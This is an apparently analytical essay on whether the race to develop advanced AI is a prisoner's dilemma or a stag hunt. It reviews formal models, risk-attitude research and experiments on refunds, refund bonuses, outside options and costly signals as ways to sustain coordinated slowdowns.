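Formal models of the race give different results largely because they make different assumptions about how bad a disaster would be for the party that causes it. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), was the first to formalise how rivals for superintelligence skimp on safety, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The 2016 paper found that competitive pressure makes disaster more likely, as does knowing too much about a rival's progress. Roussel and colleagues find a stag hunt in their model partly because they allow disaster to be worse than losing the race, which the earlier model did not.

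*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a reckless team loses only its own gains in a disaster. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and we ignore the small profits made along the way, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones once the risk of disaster passes 33 per cent. However, R exceeds T only when the risk is above 67 per cent, and safety is risk-dominant only above 78 per cent. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma over a much wider range of risks than in the essay's example, where disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

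Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other to develop safely. The promise binds only if both make it, and a team that breaks it can be slowed down as punishment, while a team that openly refuses faces no penalty. In simulations where players copy whichever strategies do best, this makes safe development more common where it benefits everyone, without suppressing risk-taking where the risk is low. But if punishing a team slows the punisher equally, some teams still break their promises. In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had discussed, without a formal model, how developers might turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

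*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one will develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. If either accelerates, both suffer the same loss from the added danger. Suppose arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2, and a country that keeps the normal pace while the other accelerates has a 20 per cent chance of arriving first. Accelerating while the other keeps the normal pace then raises a country's chance of arriving first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 2.4 and in a stag hunt if it is above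 2.4. The cooperation threshold is 2.4 divided by the shared loss, so if the loss is 4, a country needs 60 per cent confidence that the other will keep the normal pace to do the same.

Repetition does less to encourage cooperation here than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because the game ends once AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues find that the threat of future acceleration can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual caution is better for the players in the meantime. The threat therefore weakens as AGI gets closer, which is also when cheating becomes most valuable.

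Even a very high risk of catastrophe may not stop companies that care only about their own business from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that race through the final stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen that stage to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt. Gan attributes most of the difference in risk to the contest for commercial leadership. But the model is weak evidence that laboratories would race despite such a risk, because Gan set the strength of that contest so that they would race at the assumed speed.

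Whether the race is a stag hunt depends partly on whose interests count. A company that sees disaster only as the end of its profits may be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the danger is large, whereas someone in the same company who sees disaster as the possible death of everyone may be in a stag hunt at a risk of a few per cent. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Their statements suggest a stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it would pause if they did.

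### When developers can watch each other

Real developers can change speed as they go, which can make restraint stable even among companies that care only about profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk disaster whenever their technology gets ahead of safety research. In one version, safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed, and a firm's progress raises its own profits twice as much as its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 1, keeping to a safe pace is stable and constant racing is not.

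In this model, a leader that slows down alone can lose very little and still be better off racing. With a disaster rate of 0.9, a leader that briefly slows down against a rival that never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing. A small guarantee could close that 1.5 per cent gap.

Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten this delay, which gives a strategic reason for the one step that Amodei's essay committed Anthropic to take alone.

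However, watching a rival closely also makes it less risky to wait for the rival to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. Both firms race until disaster when trust is low and very probably stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and slightly faster detection can eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, because each firm would rather see the other stop first. Much faster detection restores that outcome. A fallback that makes waiting comfortable could also keep both firms from stopping early.

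### More racers and unequal ones

If a third developer will not stop racing, two that hold back can end up in the same position as one that cooperates alone. In the example with q at 20 per cent, they get −26 each instead of 0. Either would do better by racing too, however much the two trust each other.

Adding developers also weakens safety when all of them are free to choose. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. They explain that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. In the model Han and colleagues use, the range of risks in which teams choose safety without an agreement disappears as the number of teams grows.

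When parties are in unequal positions, one may need reassurance and the other a different incentive. Roussel and colleagues model two competing states that face a 15 per cent chance of disaster if the winner has raced and none if it has paused. Suppose the states are equally advanced, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what winning requires. The formulas then produce a stag hunt if a disaster is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Below that range both states race, and above it each pauses whatever the other does.

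Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both follow the same policy, and a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader pauses whatever the other state does, but the other state races because it has its best chance of catching up while the leader is paused. Promising to protect the leader would not change this, since the leader is already willing to pause alone. The state behind needs a larger share of the benefits if it loses, or a reason to fear disaster more, before it will pause too.

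This result holds only if the leader can still win after pausing. In the earlier example, by contrast, a party that holds back gives up the prize. If q is 20 per cent and one developer has a 90 per cent chance of winning a race between the two, the leader has to be 59 per cent sure that the other will hold back, while the developer behind has to be only 14 per cent sure. A slowdown therefore appeals most to the leader if it preserves the developers' order, and most to those behind if it erases the lead.

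## Do differences in risk attitude decide who cooperates?

Two developers in the same position may make different choices because one minds uncertainty more, even if they agree about the danger and about each other. A party's risk attitude is how much expected gain it would give up to avoid a spread of possible outcomes. Most of the thresholds so far are for risk-neutral parties, which would give up nothing because they care only about averages. In theory, caution raises the threshold for cooperating, but experimental results are mixed on whether cautious people cooperate less.

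### How caution changes the threshold

Mohammadi and colleagues describe risk attitudes with the entropic risk measure, a formula that converts an uncertain payoff Z into the certain payoff that a player would value equally:

(1/β) × ln(E[e^(βZ)])

Here E means the average over the possible outcomes, and β is the player's risk attitude. A negative β gives extra weight to low payoffs, so the player is risk-averse, while a positive β gives extra weight to high payoffs, so the player is risk-seeking. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary average. Suppose a coin toss pays 4 or nothing. A risk-neutral player values it at 2, a player with a β of −0.5 values it at 1.13, and a player with a β of 2 values it at 3.65.

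The cooperation threshold keeps its earlier form, except that each payoff x becomes e^(βx):

p = (e^(βP) − e^(βS)) / ((e^(βR) − e^(βT)) + (e^(βP) − e^(βS)))

With the hunters' original payoffs (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2), the risk-neutral threshold is two-thirds. A cautious hunter (β = −0.5) has a threshold of 0.88. He gives the regret of hunting stag alone about seven times as much weight as the regret of missing a successful hunt, compared with twice as much for a risk-neutral hunter. A bold hunter (β = 2) has a threshold of 0.02, so he hunts stag unless he is almost certain that his partner won't.

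The size of the stakes also matters under this measure. Doubling every payoff raises the cautious hunter's threshold from 0.88 to 0.96 but doesn't change a risk-neutral hunter's. If real parties behave this way, persuading them that more is at stake could make the cautious ones less willing to cooperate. However, some other common measures of risk attitude don't produce this effect, so it comes from the formula rather than from evidence about people.

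### A group that stays divided

Mohammadi and colleagues apply the formula to a large group whose members hunt in random pairs. From time to time, one member reconsiders which animal to hunt and chooses the one that is best for him, given how many others currently hunt stag. Occasionally he chooses the wrong one by mistake.

In their example, 30 per cent of the group are bold hunters and 70 per cent are cautious ones, with the values of β above. If the bold hunt stag and the cautious hunt hare, any hunter's partner will hunt stag with probability 0.3. This is far above the bold hunters' threshold of 0.02 and far below the cautious hunters' threshold of 0.88, so nobody wants to switch.

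The average payoff in this divided group is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 they would each get if everyone hunted hare and less than half of the 4 they would each get if everyone hunted stag. The bold hunters average only 1.2 because their partners usually hunt hare. The cautious hunters average 2.3, but they would also do better if everyone hunted stag.

The division is hard to undo. A group of 100 needs only 3 mistakes to go from everyone hunting hare to being divided, but 28 to go back. It needs 13 mistakes to go from everyone hunting stag to being divided, and 58 to go back. As mistakes become rarer, the group therefore spends almost all of its time divided.

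This result requires the two thresholds to differ by more than one-half and the bolder hunters to be risk-seeking. If nobody were risk-seeking, everyone would end up hunting hare. Few companies would pay 3.65 for a coin toss worth 2 on average, so the example suggests that risk attitudes could divide a group but is weaker evidence that they divide AI developers.

### What would bring the cautious in

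Mohammadi and colleagues do not consider protecting a lone cooperator, but their formula can be used to calculate how much protection the cautious hunters would need. The table below shows how the thresholds change as S, the lone stag hunter's payoff, rises.

| Lone stag hunter's payoff (S) | Risk-neutral threshold | Cautious threshold (β = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
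| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 1.81 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

In the divided group, a guarantee of one unit would achieve nothing, because the cautious hunters would still hunt stag only if at least 73 per cent of the group did. The sponsor would also have to pay each stag hunter in 70 per cent of his hunts, indefinitely.

If S rises to about 1.81, the cautious threshold falls just below 0.30, the share of the group that already hunts stag. A cautious hunter who reconsiders then joins them, which makes stag more attractive to the next one, until everyone hunts stag and nobody claims the guarantee. For this to happen, the guarantee has to cover about 90 per cent of what a lone stag hunter gives up. Stag is risk-dominant at that level. Mohammadi and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis, but the threshold formula still applies.

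They instead consider a planner who can change the hunters' risk attitudes. In their example, 100 risk-neutral hunters would all hunt hare in the long run. The planner has to give at least 34 of them a β of 2 before everyone ends up hunting stag. Changing only 33 is not enough, however reckless those 33 become. The change also has to be large enough, because in this example a β below about 0.28 would fail even if the planner gave it to almost everyone.

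Making too few hunters bold can be worse than changing none. If the planner changes between about 4 and 33 per cent of them, the group ends up divided, with an average payoff below 2. Adding bold hunters is less efficient than changing existing ones, because the original hunters all stay cautious, and the planner would have to add 51.

Mohammadi and colleagues consider autonomous agents whose designers can train them to accept more risk. Nobody can set the risk attitude of a rival company or a foreign government this way. A fallback for those parties would have to change the payoffs instead, and the most cautious parties would need the most protection.

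### A test that removes risk attitudes

Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether risk attitudes explain why people fail to cooperate in stag hunts. They first combined data from eight earlier experiments, in which 970 people played 18 versions of the game with changing partners and no chance to talk beforehand. The basin of attraction of stag, which is one minus the threshold, ranged from 0.125 to 0.67. People tended to choose stag more often when the basin was larger, and this pattern became clearer once they had some experience. But among games with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 per cent.

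In most of the earlier experiments, hare was the safer choice by a similar margin, so the effect of changing the payoffs was hard to see. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, both players got 90 points if both hunted stag and 60 if both hunted hare. The other two payoffs, S and T, differed between games.

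The table below shows the four games in which T was 65. They differ only in S, so comparing them directly tests the effect of protecting a lone cooperator.

| S | Risk-neutral threshold | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |

Better protection made students more willing to hunt stag from the start, and the gap between the games widened with experience. By the last round, the students in the best-protected game had mostly learned to trust each other, while those in the worst-protected game had mostly learned not to.

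Across all sixteen games, increasing stag's basin of attraction had little effect while hare was risk-dominant and a large effect once stag was. This loosely matches the tipping point at one-half predicted by the theory of global games. However, in one game with a basin of 0.53, only 40 per cent chose stag in the last round, compared with 50 per cent in a game with a basin of 0.20. In another game where stag was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another.

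Dal Bó and colleagues also had other students play only one of these games instead of sixteen at once. More of them chose stag, even in a game where hare was risk-dominant. The number of options does not seem to explain the difference, because offering five actions instead of two had little effect. In the sixteen-game version, students were initially more likely to choose stag in a game if the neighboring games on the screen had larger basins.

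To test the effect of risk attitudes, Dal Bó and colleagues had another 70 students play the same sixteen games for chances of winning money. Each point was worth a 1 per cent chance of winning $35. Since a student would get either $35 or nothing from the game, cautious and bold students alike did best by maximising their expected points. If risk aversion had been keeping people from hunting stag, more of them should have hunted stag when paid this way.

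It made almost no difference. The two groups differed significantly in only three of the sixteen games in the first round, and in none in the last round. Three of the eight earlier experiments had used the same payment method, and they showed no consistent effect either. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk attitudes do not explain why people fail to coordinate.

This is strong evidence about the average person playing for $35, provided that the students understood the payment method, but it is weaker evidence about differences between people. The method could have made cautious students bolder and bold students more cautious without changing the average.

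### Do cautious people cooperate less?

In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared how the same people chose in lotteries and in games with other people. The participants were 174 people in Frankfurt and Barcelona, mostly students, and 86 people at a meeting in Cologne, mostly members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. In each decision, a participant could take a safe payment of between €1.50 and €15 or try for €15. Trying paid off two-thirds of the time in the lottery, but in the games it paid off only if enough other members of the group also tried.

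In all three cities, people who took the lottery more often also tried to cooperate more often, but the effect was modest. In Frankfurt, someone who took the lottery two more times out of ten than average also tried to cooperate about one more time out of ten. By comparison, raising the number of others needed from a third of the group to all of it reduced attempts to cooperate by about three out of ten.

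Groups could fail even with a very good offer if many members had to cooperate. Heinemann and colleagues used the choices made in Frankfurt to calculate how often a randomly chosen group would succeed. If everyone had to cooperate and the safe payment was only €1.50, a group of four would succeed 37 per cent of the time and a group of ten only 2 per cent. If only a third of the others had to cooperate, groups would succeed at least 98 per cent of the time, even with a safe payment of €7.50. The number of parties an agreement needs may therefore matter much more than how cautious they are.

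In the published version of the study, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) found that a model in which players don't know one another's risk aversion described the players' choices well. However, the link between lottery choices and cooperation could also come from beliefs, since people who like taking risks may assume that others do too and so expect more cooperation.

Büyükboyacı Hanay (2014), in *Risk attitudes and the stag-hunt game*, found instead that when players received information about their partner's risk attitude, their willingness to choose the risky action depended on that attitude but not on their own. Expectations about a partner can be self-fulfilling. If a player expects a cautious partner to play safe, she should play safe too, even if the partner would have cooperated.

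A party may then want to look bolder than it is. In *Coordination with indirect messages in the stag-hunt game*, Büyükboyacı and Küçükşenel (2017) modelled a player who can send a message about her risk attitude before the game, and assumed that the other player always believes it. In the outcome they describe, bold and moderately cautious senders both present themselves as bold, and both players then cooperate. The most cautious senders admit that they are cautious, and both players play safe.

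This matters for fallbacks because asking for protection may reveal that a party is nervous. The protection would lower that party's threshold for cooperating, but the request could make its partner less confident. An agreement can avoid this by offering the same protection to any party that ends up cooperating alone, so nobody has to ask.

Risk attitudes are only one way in which people differ. Silva combined 2,528 choices from ten stag hunt experiments and found that they were easier to predict with a measure that allowed for unobserved personal tastes, which could be as simple as what each participant wanted the money for. The gap Silva found between games with the same threshold seems to reflect how much more players earn by hunting stag together than by hunting hare together. If so, a smaller agreement that makes failure less bad could discourage cooperation more than the threshold formula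 implies.

### Gambling on a person instead of a lottery

Someone who dislikes lotteries may not mind depending on another person, or it may be the other way round. Suppose a hunter thinks her partner is 70 per cent likely to hunt stag. If she cared only about the payoffs and their probabilities, she would value hunting stag as much as playing a machine that paid the same amounts with the same probabilities.

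She might not, because the machine's 70 per cent is known, while her estimate of her partner could be wrong. Being let down by a person may also feel worse than losing to a machine. But she can put herself in her partner's place and see that he wants the stag as much as she does, which might reassure her.

Bolton, Feldhaus and Ockenfels (2016), in *Social Interaction Promotes Risk Taking in a Stag Hunt Game*, found that people took more risk when the uncertainty came from another person. Earlier researchers had found the opposite in trust games, in which one player hands over money and the other can profit by keeping it. In a stag hunt, a player gains nothing by deserting a partner who cooperates. Bolton and his colleagues suggest that games in which players have the same interests make people more trusting. So developers who see their competition as a stag hunt may be more willing to take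 a chance on each other than those who see it as a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) tried to separate a person's attitude to depending on others from her attitude to lotteries. They asked 228 participants in Berlin how likely their partners were to choose each action in a stag hunt, and how much money they would accept instead of playing. The researchers compared this amount with the amount each participant would accept instead of a lottery with matching payoffs and probabilities. The two amounts could differ because a participant disliked depending on another person whatever the odds, or because she was pessimistic and gave the better outcome less weight than her own estimate justified.

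The median participant showed no general dislike of depending on another person, but was slightly pessimistic, treating the better outcome as about 6.5 percentage points less likely than she had said it was. With the same pessimism, a risk-neutral hunter who otherwise needed to be 67 per cent sure of his partner would need to be about 73 per cent sure. The estimate is rough because Bruttel and colleagues excluded 102 of the 228 participants from their main analysis for giving inconsistent answers. In the full sample, the pessimism was about twice as large.

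In another game, where each player did best by choosing differently from the other, the median participant was optimistic. The same people seemed cautious in one situation and bold in another. How a company takes other kinds of risk may therefore be of little help in predicting how it will act in a stag hunt.

Bruttel and colleagues also criticise Heinemann and colleagues' method. In the earlier games, everyone in a group faced the same safe payment, so raising it gave the other players a reason to stop cooperating too. The payment at which a participant stopped cooperating therefore reflected both her expectations of the others and her own dislike of uncertainty. This makes it hard to use as a measure of how she feels about depending on other people, though it is still a good measure of when she would cooperate.

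### From students to boards and governments

Most of these participants were students deciding for themselves, with little money at stake. Heinemann and colleagues expected people to become more risk-averse with larger payoffs. At the Mensa meeting in Cologne, where participants were aged 16 to 51, people tried to cooperate about 0.7 more times out of ten for each additional ten years of age. If that holds more widely, older executives and officials might be more cooperative than students, but people at a Mensa meeting are unusual in other ways.

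Leaders also decide on behalf of other people. In *Risk preferences, responsibility, and self-monitoring in a Stag Hunt* (2017), risk-averse participants became more cautious when their choice also determined another person's payoff, while risk-loving participants took more risk. Participants who paid close attention to how others saw them were also more likely to change their choice. If responsibility affects executives and heads of government in the same way, risk attitudes could matter more among them than among students. But being responsible for a company or a country is very different from being responsible for one other player's payoff.

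An organisation can also be cautious because of its circumstances rather than its leader's temperament. Like Jervis's starving hunter, a company that is short of cash may be unable to risk cooperating when others might not. A new investor could make that company seem bolder without changing anyone's attitude to risk.

The leader's interests may also differ from the organisation's. A chief executive might be dismissed for slowing down alone and losing the company's lead, but might keep the job after racing along with everyone else, even if all the companies suffer. Compensating the company for its lost revenue would not protect the executive. A fallback has to reduce the loss for whoever makes the decision. In a government, that may be a minister who needs to show that the country wasn't cheated.

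A company's voting rule can also affect whether it cooperates. Suppose a board has five directors who each think a rival is 75 per cent likely to slow down, and their thresholds for slowing down too are 50, 60, 67, 80 and 88 per cent. The company slows down if a majority is enough, but not if the vote has to be unanimous. Protection that reassures the two most cautious directors would therefore change the outcome only if the vote has to be unanimous.

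### When optimism looks like boldness

A developer that keeps racing because it believes the danger is small may look as if it likes taking risks. The confident and worried developers in the earlier example were both risk-neutral. They faced different games only because the confident one put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and the worried one at 20 per cent.

The difference matters because each reason for racing calls for a different remedy. Suppose two developers face the hunters' original payoffs. The first is risk-neutral and thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to slow down. It races because it needs that likelihood to be 67 per cent, so an inspection that raised its estimate by ten percentage points would lead it to slow down. The second has a β of −0.5 and thinks its rival is 75 per cent likely to slow down. The same inspection would leave it short of the 88 per cent it needs,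 but a guarantee of one unit would lower its threshold to 73 per cent, and it would slow down.

The remaining developer thinks the danger is so small that it faces a prisoner's dilemma, so neither the inspection nor the guarantee would change its decision. Like the confident developer, it would need evidence of greater danger or a different division of the prize. Someone who saw only that all three were racing could not tell which remedy each needed.

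Mistaken beliefs about what the other parties will do can also look like differences in risk attitude. Heinemann and colleagues estimated that most of their participants were too pessimistic about the chance of success when only a third of the others had to cooperate, and too optimistic when two-thirds or all of them did. Such pessimism may make someone who turns down an easy agreement look timid, and such optimism may make someone who joins a very demanding one look brave.

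Experimenters can separate these explanations by asking participants what they believe and offering them lotteries with known odds. Negotiators could try something similar by asking each party how likely it thinks a disaster is, how likely it thinks the others are to comply, and what it would lose if they didn't. A party that wants a bigger guarantee might exaggerate its fears. But if a party says it fears being the only one to comply and then turns down full protection against that, it probably has another reason for refusing to cooperate.

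## What have experiments with refunds, outside options and exit rights found?

Experimenters have offered people full protection against cooperating alone and counted how many still don't cooperate. *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) used a threshold public goods game, in which a group gets something that benefits all its members only if contributions reach a set level. Each member of a group of seven received $5 to keep or contribute. If enough members contributed, all seven received $10, including those who had kept their $5. Otherwise, the contributors lost their money. About 51 per cent of people contributed when the group needed three contributors, and 64 per cent when it needed five.

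People might keep their $5 because they are afraid of wasting it, or because they hope to free-ride on other people's contributions. Dawes and colleagues removed one motive at a time. A money-back guarantee returned the contributions if the group failed, so contributors didn't risk wasting their money. A "fair share" rule prevented free-riding by making everyone pay if the group succeeded. Across three replications, the guarantee did no better than the original game, while the fair-share rule increased contributions significantly.

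Dawes and colleagues had expected the guarantee to weaken its own effect, because people who thought it would make others contribute would have less reason to contribute themselves. For example, if the group needs five contributors and each of the other six members contributes 60 per cent of the time, there is a 31 per cent chance that exactly four others contribute, in which case your contribution gains you $5. There is a 23 per cent chance that five or six others do, in which case contributing costs you $5 because the group would have succeeded without you. If fewer than four contribute, you get your money back, so you do better on average by contributing. But if the guarantee makes the others confident enough to contribute 80 per cent of the time, the chance of gaining $5 falls to 25 per cent and the chance of losing $5 rises to 66 per cent, so you do better on average by keeping your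 money.

Under the fair-share rule, the more confident you are that others will contribute, the more reason you have to contribute, because you lose $5 only if the group fails. If the others are 60 per cent likely to contribute, you should still hold back, but at 80 per cent you should contribute. In the hunters' terms, the guarantee raises S and the fair-share rule lowers T. Raising S was not enough here because the group didn't need everybody, so T was higher than R whenever enough others contributed.

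Participants' stated expectations of each other only partly supported this explanation. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the guarantee. The Cooperation Databank, which collects results from such experiments, lists one of the refund comparisons with 119 participants and an effect about as large as its standard error.

Refunds worked better when people could choose how much to give. *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market* (Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, 1989) found that guaranteeing a refund raised contributions, although groups still failed when members tried to pay a little less than their share. *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) found that people gave more when they could contribute any amount of their money instead of all or nothing, and that guaranteeing a refund encouraged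 them further. One possible reason is that a refund makes it safe to offer more than one's share, which people can't do when they must give all or nothing.

A guarantee can also change behaviour without being reliable. In an experiment by the economist James Andreoni, buyers had to trust sellers, who could promise refunds without having to pay them. The promise made buyers more trusting and left them better off, but sellers honoured only 17 per cent of refund requests, according to the American Economic Association. Buyers would have gained more from an enforced promise.

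### Paying people who are let down

Even a perfect refund gives nobody a positive reason to go first. It makes S equal to P, so someone who expects the others to hold back gets the same whether or not she contributes. A good project can then fail simply because people expect it to, as Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) points out. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok, who writes for that blog, proposed a remedy he calls a dominant assurance contract or refund bonus. He explains it in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). If the project fails, contributors get their money back plus a bonus, which makes S higher than P.

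*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* describes ten villagers who could pave a road that costs $90 and is worth $15 to each of them. Contributing also takes $1 worth of trouble, so each villager gains $5 if all ten split the cost equally. But each would gain $15 if the others paved the road without their help, so nobody contributes.

The builder then offers a contract. He will pave the road only if all ten contribute, and if anyone refuses, the contributors will share $20 of his money. If the other nine contribute, Frank gains $5 by joining and nothing by refusing, because without him there is no road. If Frank joins and one of the others refuses, he gets his money back and a ninth of the $20, which leaves him $1.22 ahead after his trouble. So he should join no matter what the others do. The same is true of every villager, and if they all see this,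 the builder never pays the $20.

The contract's bonus removes the fear of contributing in vain, and villagers can't free-ride because all ten must join. But this requirement also means that one villager who dislikes the road can block it, at the builder's expense. If the builder needed only eight contributors, Frank could again hope that eight others would pay.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses in groups where a project could succeed without every member pledging. The data came from 280 students at Purdue University, in groups of ten. Each project cost 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each member, who knew only their own value. Every project was worth more to the group than it cost. Members had two minutes to pledge money, could see all pledges as they came in, and could not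 withdraw their own. If the project failed, everyone got a refund and, under some rules, a bonus of 20 per cent of what they had pledged.

| Rule | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects | Members who gave nothing to failed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 | 22% |
| Refund and bonus on any pledge | 60.5% | 29 | 8% |
| Refund and bonus on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 8% |

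Both bonuses helped, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered. With a bonus on any pledge, people kept giving but waited for one another to cover the remaining amount. In 94 per cent of these campaigns, pledges came close enough to the target that a single member could have profited by paying the rest, yet about 40 per cent of the campaigns failed. Paying the bonus only on early pledges brought in more money before this waiting began, and people kept giving after the bonus expired. A 10 per cent bonus worked less well than a 20 per cent one.

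Cason and colleagues compare the bonus to deposit insurance because in theory nobody claims it. In the laboratory, however, the sponsor had to pay in at least a third of campaigns. The figures imply an average cost per campaign of about 21 experimental dollars (7 per cent of the target) for a bonus on any pledge and 13 (4 per cent) for an early bonus. They found that the additional successes could cover this cost.

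Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that investors can also infer that a project is good from its sponsor's willingness to offer a bonus. A sponsor with a strong project is less likely to have to pay the bonus and is therefore more willing to offer it. An experiment supported their argument.

The same three economists have since tested bonuses where refusing to join is especially tempting. In the experiment that Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) summarises, a buyer needed several owners to sell, and an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. Owners who agreed to sell got a bonus if too few others did. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus raised the number of sales by 35 per cent, and groups reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often. This is the most relevant of the bonus experiments, because a developer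 that stays out of a slowdown while its rivals join is in a similar position to an owner who holds out. But all the bonus experiments come from a small circle of researchers that includes the mechanism's inventor, and independent teams have yet to show that it works as well.

### Giving up a good alternative

A better outside option usually makes cooperation harder, but it can have the opposite effect if a player visibly gives it up first. Suppose that before the stag hunt, one hunter can go home and take 3.5 for certain, and his partner can see whether he does. If he stays, his partner can reason as follows:

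1. Hunting hare would bring him 3 at most.
2. He has just turned down 3.5, so he can't be planning to hunt hare.
3. He must be planning to hunt stag, and must expect me to do the same.
4. I should therefore hunt stag, which brings me 4.

The first hunter can foresee this, so he stays and hunts stag. Game theorists call this forward induction, which means inferring what a player will do next from what that player has already given up. An option worth 1 would not work, because hunting hare always brings more than that, so turning the option down would not show which animal he plans to hunt. If the option stayed open, so that anyone who hunted hare could still collect 3.5, the cooperation threshold would rise from 67 to 88 per cent. An alternative can therefore help an agreement if it expires when a party joins, but harm the agreement if it remains available afterwards.

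People follow forward induction only some of the time. In an early experiment, published in 1993 by Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross, two players wanted to coordinate but each preferred a different outcome. A player who had passed up a good outside option usually got the outcome she preferred. However, an option too small for forward induction to apply also helped her, so the good option may have worked partly by drawing attention to her. *Costly Preplay Communication and Coordination in Stag-Hunt Games* (Büyükboyacı and Küçükşenel, 2016) lists five experiments that support forward induction and five that do not.

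In an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993), eighteen people bid for nine places in a coordination game. Groups playing this kind of game without an auction tended to settle for a mediocre outcome. With the auction, the price rose until a buyer could profit only if the group reached the best outcome, and the groups then reached it. This may be partly because pessimists did not buy places. If so, a high entry price helps by screening them out as well as by revealing buyers' intentions.

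### Costly first moves

A player can also show her intentions by spending money. In Büyükboyacı and Küçükşenel's stag hunt, the safe action paid 570 tokens. The risky one paid 770 if both players chose it, but 70 to a player who chose it alone. One player could first spend 70 tokens to send a message. If she did so and then played safe, she would end up with 500 tokens, less than the 570 she could have had without sending it. So a player who buys the message must intend to take the risk.

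In theory, she doesn't even have to pay. She could secure 700 by paying, so if she keeps her money, she must expect more than 700, which only the risky action offers. Her partner should therefore take the risk whether or not she pays, so charging for messages would do no harm.

Büyükboyacı and Küçükşenel ran an experiment with 240 students in Ankara. When players could announce their intended action for free, both took the risk 67 per cent of the time. When the announcement cost 70 tokens, that fell to 38 per cent, as people sent fewer messages and their partners did not take silence as a sign of confidence. When the message was about the sender's risk attitude instead, charging for it raised the figure from 9 to 16 per cent, still far below the rates for announced actions. Blume, Kriss and Weber let both players send messages and found that a small charge greatly reduced the use of messages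 but left coordination as high as before. A paid message is therefore a poor substitute for a free one if the charge stops people from sending it.

Spending may work better when it also improves the joint project. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) had 606 Purdue students play three-round games in pairs. In each round, both players first decided whether to invest, and then each chose a team task or an individual one. The individual task paid 73 points. The team task initially paid 87 if both chose it but only 17 to someone who chose it alone, so choosing it made sense only if a player was at least 80 per cent sure their partner would too. Each investment cost 15 points and raised the joint payoff by between 2 and 20 points for the rest of the game.

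Students were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the team task if their partner had just invested than if the partner had not, in otherwise identical situations. This was probably because they read an investment as a sign of what their partner would do next. Gill and colleagues considered two other explanations. If students were punishing partners who had not invested, the effect should have been stronger among students who had invested themselves, but it wasn't significantly stronger. If they were responding only to the better joint payoff, the effect should have grown with the value of the investment, but it did not.

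The effect is modest, since students chose the team task 86 per cent of the time overall. Investing also did not guarantee success. In a quarter of the games, the pair failed to choose the team task together in every round. Many students invested less than was best for the pair, since half of the benefit went to their partner.

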